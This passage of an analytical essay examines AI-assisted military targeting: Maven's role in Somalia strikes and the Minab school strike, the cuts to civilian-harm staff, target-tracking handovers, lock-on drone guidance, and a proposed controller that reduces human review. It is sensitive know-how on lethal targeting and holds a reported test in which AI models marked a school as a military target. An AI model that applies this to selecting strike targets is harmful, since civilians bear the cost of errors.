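Amnesty counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, according to AFP. If that count is comparable with Airwars' figures, more than half of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place under the new rules. The monthly rate would have been about 2 before the declaration, nearly 4 between the declaration and Maven's arrival, and more than 6 in the two years after that. Maven could have caused the last increase, or the new rules may have taken time to have their full effect.

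The number of strikes later fell while the Pentagon continued developing Maven. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. AI may have made a high rate of strikes easier to sustain, but a president could still reduce that rate.

The deaths are also hard to count. Airwars took over the monitoring of Somalia in spring 2019, re-examined older events and added many local sources. In February 2020 its minimum for the whole period since 2007 was 71 civilians killed, while US Africa Command admitted two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The 2026 analysis has a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars must have added deaths or counted allegations that it had left out before. If recent strikes left more photographs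 and online posts than older ones, some of the rise in recorded harm may reflect better records.

Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. His remark describes an attitude to risk that could have increased harm with or without the software.

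### Iran, 2026

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One of them was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people on 28 February, at least 123 of them children.

The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Military Times cites satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the compound appears between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, brightly painted walls and a football pitch were visible, and the school later had its own website.

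The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Officials involved in it anonymously told Bloomberg that it had found a series of preventable failures, in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the school kept its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded it into Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

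The officials said the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Work on target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

A school can't escape, so target loss doesn't explain why nobody checked again. The deadline came from the campaign plan, which was to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. Surprise could arguably matter even for fixed targets, because officers and equipment may leave a naval base once a war starts. That is a reason to strike early, but not to leave checking until the last few days. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound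 had probably been on a target list the US compiled over decades.

Reviewers would also have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, according to Albergotti's sources. Without comparing old and new satellite pictures, they would have had little reason to doubt the entry. An internet search or Iranian business listings could have revealed the school. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look beyond the file.

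If such a check took ten minutes per target, a thousand targets would need 167 hours of work. Central Command's civilian-harm team once had ten people, who could have done that in about two working days. The one person who remained would have needed about 21 working days. The real work would be harder, and Bloomberg's article says it is unclear whether the team's review would have raised questions about Minab. But the example suggests that a force can relieve the pressure of that many targets by hiring people.

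In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. Members of Congress had demanded the American findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By the autumn, the US had not published its investigators' report, which the officials said had been nearly complete for months, and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

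### Did AI cause the mistake at Minab?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who compile and maintain target lists. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources also listed overreliance on AI. Both explanations can be right. People left the wrong label in the database, and others may not have looked for such errors because they thought the software would. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school.

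Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. An automatic check was thus possible within months of the strike, but nothing published shows whether it would have caught this error.

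Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because it can compare far more information than people. A test by the research institute Vals AI casts doubt on this. The researchers gave general-purpose AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children on a playground, and asked for military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of ordinary runs. Results differed considerably between developers' models.

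The test did not include Maven, and the researchers asked the models to find targets rather than check an existing entry for errors. A model might do much better if it could search the web, or if it also received an older image and had to list what had changed. Until someone tests those tasks, there is little basis for saying that AI would have saved the school.

Comparing Maven's error rate with that of older methods in Iran would also be difficult. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there. Nearly every mistaken strike would therefore have involved Maven, whether or not it made mistakes more likely, and too few strikes were made without it for a comparison.

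### Fewer reviewers and fewer records

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up a staff of civilian-harm specialists. They watch who enters and leaves a building to judge whether it is, for example, a headquarters or a school. They also estimate how many civilians are nearby and may suggest a smaller bomb. Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, reports that there were more than 150 of these specialists before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts and about two dozen afterwards. Bloomberg reports that fewer than 20 remain. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program*, senior officers had advised Hegseth against the cuts.

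In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the programme. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) says the review found that meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other jobs, and officials had halted some funding, all without a formal decision to end the work. The inspector general also warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون* adds that the department had not fully met any of the programme's main objectives by their deadline at the end of 2025, and had stopped funding a platform for tracking civilian harm.

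Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the programme's assessments of civilian harm, called the inspector general's report a whitewash for omitting that officials had tried to shut the programme down at once. By the end of August, a proposal to restore the staff to about 70 was awaiting Hegseth's approval.

The Pentagon has meanwhile given some of the work to software. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed the work up. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* says that service members now use Maven to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI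 Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection". Maven may be faster, and it could help if it uses sources that the targeting staff didn't. But if it assesses the civilian surroundings using the same database that was used for the target, an outdated entry will cause errors in both checks.

### What the casualty counts leave out

As in Gaza, longer identity checks do little to protect bystanders near a correctly identified target. Their benefit therefore depends on how many of the dead civilians the force mistook for targets and how many were bystanders.

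Most casualty data doesn't separate mistaken identity from other causes of civilian harm. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025, which killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians. The review breaks the total down by country and time of day, among other things, but the published results don't show how many of the strikes hit the wrong person.

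For a 2021 New York Times investigation, Azmat Khan examined 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and visited many of the sites. The military had cited misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Those sites weren't a random sample, so the shares can't be applied to all strikes, but the gap suggests that official reviews miss many misidentifications.

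Even a perfect record of wrong strikes would not show an outsider whether longer checks prevent them, because the outsider would also need to know how many checks of each length were made. Suppose a force has made 50 wrong strikes after short checks and 10 after long ones. If it made 1,000 checks of each kind, the long checks were safer, with a 1% rate of wrong strikes against 5% for the short ones. If it made 5,000 short checks and 200 long ones, the rates are reversed.

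The second pattern would not prove that long checks cause mistakes, either. Staff may spend longer on doubtful cases, which are more likely to go wrong however long staff check them. Kabul may be an example, since a clearer case would not have needed eight hours. To estimate how an extra minute of checking affects the risk of a mistake, a researcher would have to compare cases that were equally doubtful at the start.

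The number of targets lost by waiting is just as hard to estimate. The Pentagon publishes a count of some civilian deaths, and CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the figure for 2025, which excludes deaths from attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. But the Pentagon publishes no matching count of strikes that staff withheld after a check, or of targets that disappeared during one. In the earlier example of 100 flagged vehicles, a record like the Pentagon's would show that the longer check led to fewer wrong strikes, but not that it lost more real targets.

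The cases below are therefore useful for seeing how identification fails, but not for working out how often it does.

| Strike | Was the target moving? | Time available | Reported role of AI | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi leaders, 2003 | Yes, between buildings | About 45 minutes in the Mansur strike | None | Phone locations too imprecise to pick out a house |
| Somalia pickup, 2018 | Yes | Months of preparation, then a rushed attack | Not known | Staff took a woman and child for one man |
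| Barisha, 2019 | Yes | Not published | Detected a vehicle that people had missed | By the survivor's account, the judgement that the vehicle was a threat |
| Kabul, 2021 | Yes, then parked | Eight hours, with two minutes at the final location | None reported | A wrong assumption about the first house, and a missed child |
| Minab, 2026 | No | Years on a target list, then a compressed final review | Maven helped select targets; its share of the blame is disputed | An outdated record that no reviewer corrected |

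## Ways to gain time before a strike

The crew in Kabul watched a car for eight hours but had only about two minutes to look at the courtyard where the missile hit. A force can gain time where it needs it by tracking the target for longer, by committing to the strike later, or by sending reviewers only the cases that need review. It can also let the target go and wait for another chance.

### A second camera, or a satellite

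The most direct way to lower the loss rate is to put another sensor on the target. Suppose a single drone loses vans at a rate of 0.05 per minute. Tunnels and buildings that would hide the van from any aircraft account for 0.02 of that, and problems specific to the drone, such as a bad angle or a shaking camera, account for the other 0.03. If a second drone on the far side of the road made up for all the drone-specific problems, the rate would fall to 0.02, and the chance of still tracking the van after ten minutes would rise from 61% to 82%. At that rate, the ten-minute check in the earlier example is better than the two-minute one no matter how bad a wrong strike is. However, other crews can't use the second drone while it is watching the van.

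The US Air Force used to follow vehicles over a wider area with JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar detects moving objects. In a panel discussion transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the US Space Force said the 16 aircraft could cover two areas the size of West Virginia. Their crews spent the first hour of coverage working out what they were tracking. Gagnon does not expect such aircraft to survive near China at the start of a war, which is one reason the US is moving this tracking to satellites.

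The replacement is only partly in place. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, says its constellation of several hundred satellites already supports tracking ground targets (Machi, *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*). On 31 July 2026, the Space Force activated a squadron to track targets from space. The squadron is planned to have 61 posts in 2028, if Congress approves the money (Ayre, 2026, *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that satellites dedicated to ground targets could start launching as soon as 2028.

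The Space Force's programme for tracking aircraft from space has since become larger than its programme for tracking ground targets. Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI* reports that the fiscal 2027 procurement request includes more than $7 billion for satellites that track aircraft and $1 billion for those that track ground targets. The first satellites for tracking aircraft were launched in September 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* reports that they will not provide global coverage.

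The time between looks limits how far a van can move unseen. An NRO official quoted in Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says* said the number of ground-tracking satellites would depend on how often they need to view their targets. By the earlier figures, looking every minute instead of every ten would shrink the area where the van could be from 218 square km to 2.2, which could still contain about two grey vans. The commander of the squadron's parent unit calls the system an "unblinking, persistent eye", but none of these announcements includes a revisit time or a loss rate.

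A crew with four minutes left also needs someone to point the satellite at the right road. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has traditionally decided who gets priority. According to ExecutiveGov, the Space Force arranged with the National Reconnaissance Office to direct the ground-tracking satellites itself on behalf of military commanders, and a former intelligence official said the NGA felt shut out. Gagnon defends the arrangement by arguing that commanders in the field know which targets they intend to strike and which tracks they need to be surer of.

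### How a handover can give the identity to another van

Every sensor eventually has to pass the target on to another. Dan Stewart, a former senior NRO official on the same panel, said the work includes handing the target to the next collector "coming over the hill", which is sometimes a different type of sensor.

When one crew hands a target over to another, they send a position and a label, and the receiving crew have to decide which object in their own picture the label belongs to. Suppose a drone crew report the commander's van at a crossroads, and the message takes five seconds to arrive. At 50 km/h, the van will have travelled 69 metres by then. If another grey van was following 60 metres behind, it will be only 9 metres past the crossroads. The receiving crew will probably mistake the second van for the commander's, and the log will show an unbroken track despite the switch.

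Software can reduce this risk by moving the reported position forward at the van's last known speed, but that works only if the two systems' clocks and maps agree. Matching the van is harder when the sensor type changes, because radar shows a moving dot without the dent or roof rack that would distinguish one van from another. A radar that detects movement also loses the van when it parks, so a camera has to take over.

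A handover is safest when both crews watch the van at the same time. The first crew can say when it brakes or turns, and the second can check that the van it is tracking does the same. This takes more aircraft or satellites, since their coverage has to overlap.

Small errors accumulate over a long track. If a new satellite takes over every five minutes and each handover is 99% reliable, the chance that the track is still on the original van after an hour is 0.99^12, or 89%. A crew who were 95% sure at the start that the commander was in the van should now be about 84% sure. That may be much better than losing the commander, but an officer who requires 90% certainty should not approve a strike without a fresh check. If the officer sees only the original 95%, some strikes will hit the wrong target in cases where, without the handovers, the target would only have been lost.

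### Leaving the last decision until later

A weapon that reaches its target sooner leaves more time for checking. If the van is four minutes from the tunnel and a missile needs three minutes to reach the van, the strike crew have one minute to decide. If an armed drone is already overhead and its missile needs thirty seconds, they have three and a half minutes. A loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until an operator chooses a target for it, gives a similar advantage.

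An aircraft that waits while a target is verified has to stay within range, where it uses fuel and air defences can shoot it down. If a munition cannot land, its operator also has a reason to attack something before the battery runs out. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Ukrainian "mothership" drone that can carry two attack drones up to 300 km, but can return for reuse only from missions of up to 100 km. On longer missions, the mothership is lost even if its operator decides not to strike.

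Time spent overhead is most useful for a fresh identity check just before release. In the earlier example, where one lost vehicle in ten was an unnoticed swap, the ten-minute check led to 40.3 correct strikes and 4.6 wrong ones per 100 flags. Suppose the crew spend one more minute confirming that the commander is still in the van, and this catches nine swaps in ten without rejecting any real targets. Wrong strikes fall to 2.0, and correct strikes fall to 38.4 because the crew lose a few more vans in that minute. The extra minute is worthwhile if C, the harm of a wrong strike relative to the value of a correct one, is above about 0.8. The eight extra minutes of the longer check were worthwhile only if C was above 7.

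The recheck has to test whether the man is in the van the crew is now tracking. Asking the crew whether they have kept the van in view would miss the swap, because they believe they have.

After release, what the operator can do depends on how the weapon finds its target.

| Stage | What the operator can see | What the operator can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft or munition circling | Live video and any new intelligence | Check further, strike or leave |
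| Just before release | The latest picture of the van and the people near it | Hold fire |
| Weapon flying to stored coordinates | Only what a separate camera shows | Usually nothing, though some missiles accept new instructions by radio |
| Weapon following a laser spot | Live video from the aircraft holding the laser | Move the spot to empty ground, if the weapon has time to turn |
| Munition with a video link | A closer and closer view from its own camera | Steer away, while the link works |
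| Munition locked on, link jammed | Nothing from the munition | Nothing |

The duty to cancel an attack that proves mistaken is easier to carry out with weapons that an operator can steer away after launch. But the operator must still notice a reason to divert the missile. In the two minutes before the Kabul launch, a child was visible on the video and nobody reacted. Assigning one crew member only to look for reasons to stop might help more than a better radio link. Without a public count of withheld strikes, outsiders can't tell how often late checks work.

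### A machine that holds the target

Jamming often cuts Ukrainian and Russian drone pilots off from their aircraft shortly before impact. Lock-on guidance is meant to solve this. The operator chooses a target on the screen, the software stores its image, and the drone steers towards whatever matches that image, even if the target moves and the radio link fails.

A person can still confirm the target before a drone locks on. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes intercepted video from a small attack drone that loses its signal several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, a message shows that the drone is waiting for the operator to confirm the target. The drone locks on within about six seconds of that message.

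The technology has spread quickly. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years still called it "raw". It worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but frontline quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Trench Art reports that AI guidance nevertheless began to reach short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and describes the jamming problem as largely solved.

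Figures for its performance are less certain. In 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted about 80% with AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Euromaidan Press later cited a Forbes report that gave a claimed hit rate of 80% but said human pilots were still better. A hit rate also includes hits on the wrong target, such as a civilian van that the operator locked on to by mistake.

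Sometimes the lock moves to another object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute does not give a cause, but the vehicle may have looked different as the drone came closer, making the debris a better match for the stored image. If the drone had hit a family's car instead of debris, the operator's correct identification of the armoured vehicle would not have protected the family. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, worry about drones that mistake their own side for the enemy.

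Lock-on guidance lowers the loss rate during the last seconds, but it can also move the last human decision earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* says the software works over the final several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If its link is jammed, nobody can call it off during that time, even if a targeted van stops beside a bus queue. Developers could make the drone break off whenever the camera image no longer closely matches the target, but dust or smoke would also make it abandon some correct targets.

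The same kind of software is safer on an unarmed drone circling above the van, because the operator can notice and correct a wrong lock. It also frees her to study other evidence while the camera follows the van.

On some long-range drones, software may also make the final identification of the target. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a Ukrainian ministry's account of drones that navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach and search live video for military equipment. With such drones, a person may have checked only the place and the type of target.

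Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. At his company, an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. He sees a larger role for autonomy in big offensives against targets that aren't hidden.

### Fewer checks on flags that look certain

A force can also save reviewers' time by checking some flags less. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes software that decides how much human checking each flag gets. They expect that a major war would produce thousands of possible targets in a short time, and that requiring an analyst to inspect every one would create a long queue.

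The controller uses the software's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, each expressed as a number from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a dial, and might set it low in a city full of civilians and high when the enemy is about to overrun his troops.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The designer assigns each combination a level of human involvement, which is 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. If one combination is set to minimum, two to moderate and one to maximum, the weighted average is 0.5. The controller sets human involvement to minimum if the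 average is below 0.25, maximum if it is above 0.75 and moderate in between.

With maximum human involvement, a person verifies the result of every step. With minimum involvement, the software does everything up to the final approval, including choosing the weapon and estimating harm to bystanders. With moderate involvement, the software does the same work, but a person steps in if the confidence score or the risk estimate misses a strict threshold. At every level, an officer makes the final decision. To keep this approval from becoming the new bottleneck, Lowrance and colleagues would let several officers approve strikes and let busy units pass cases to others.

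The paper on the controller leaves experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the controller saves time or prevents errors. Kaza and colleagues' referral rule, which did reduce errors in the laboratory, also depended on the software's estimate of its own certainty.

The controller therefore depends on an accurate confidence score. The Air Force system that reported 90% confidence in 2021 was right about 25% of the time. If this controller had used that system's scores under a commander with a high tolerance for risk, 100 flags would have reached the approving officer with minimum involvement, and about 75 would have been wrong. At the pass rates from the earlier example, an officer with independent evidence would let through 7 or 8 of the wrong flags, while one who looked again at the same images would let through 45, along with 22 or 23 correct ones.

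More caution would not necessarily protect a commander. Under moderate involvement, a detection with a score of 90% could clear the strict threshold without an analyst looking at it. The controller sends people the cases the software is unsure about, so it can't catch the software's confident errors. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as when software trained on summer images has to find half-hidden targets in winter.

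A force could detect such a problem by fully checking a random sample of high-confidence flags. In a sample of 20, about 2 flags would be wrong if the 90% figure were accurate, compared with about 15 for the Air Force system. At ten minutes each, 20 checks take three hours and twenty minutes, and staff would have to repeat them when the weather or terrain changed. Lowrance and colleagues suggest a different spot check, in which analysts search images without the software's cues. This would reveal targets the software had missed.

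Even an accurate score covers only the type of object. That may be nearly enough for the tanks and launchers that Lowrance and colleagues mainly have in mind, but not for the grey van.

### Letting the target go

If none of these measures gives the crew enough certainty in time, they can hold fire and look for the van another day. Suppose they are 95% sure now and C is 9. Striking is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05, or 0.50. If there is a 60% chance of another opportunity at which they would be 99% sure, waiting is worth 0.60 × (0.99 − 9 × 0.01), or 0.54. Waiting is then slightly better, even though the crew could already justify a strike and would have a 40% chance of never getting another opportunity.

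There are other military reasons to wait. The commander may lead the crew to his rockets or his superiors. He may later be on an empty road instead of at home with his family, though he will be harder to track there. A strike on the wrong van might warn him that someone is looking for him, and he could change cars.

Waiting is hardest to justify in a major war. Lowrance and colleagues point out that staff in counterinsurgency campaigns sometimes had weeks or months to develop a target because few targets appeared. They expect thousands of targets in a war against a large army, many of which could fire on American troops. Vehicles will also often move in the one to four days between planning and attack, so a force that waits may have to search for them again.

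Waiting also gives the target time to do harm. In the example, striking now would be the better choice if the expected loss from what the commander might do in the meantime were more than 0.04. If he were about to launch rockets at a town, that loss could be far greater.

The crew need evidence of the threat as well as of the target's identity. When a launcher raises a loaded missile, they can see at once what it is and that it is dangerous. A van is dangerous only if the wanted man is inside or the boxes in the back are rocket parts, so doubt about the identity is also doubt about the threat. In Kabul, staff feared that the car would reach the airport within moments because they already believed it belonged to ISIS-K. When the danger depends on where a vehicle is going, the force may be able to gain time to identify the driver by reducing the danger without a strike, for example by closing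 a gate or moving people away from it.
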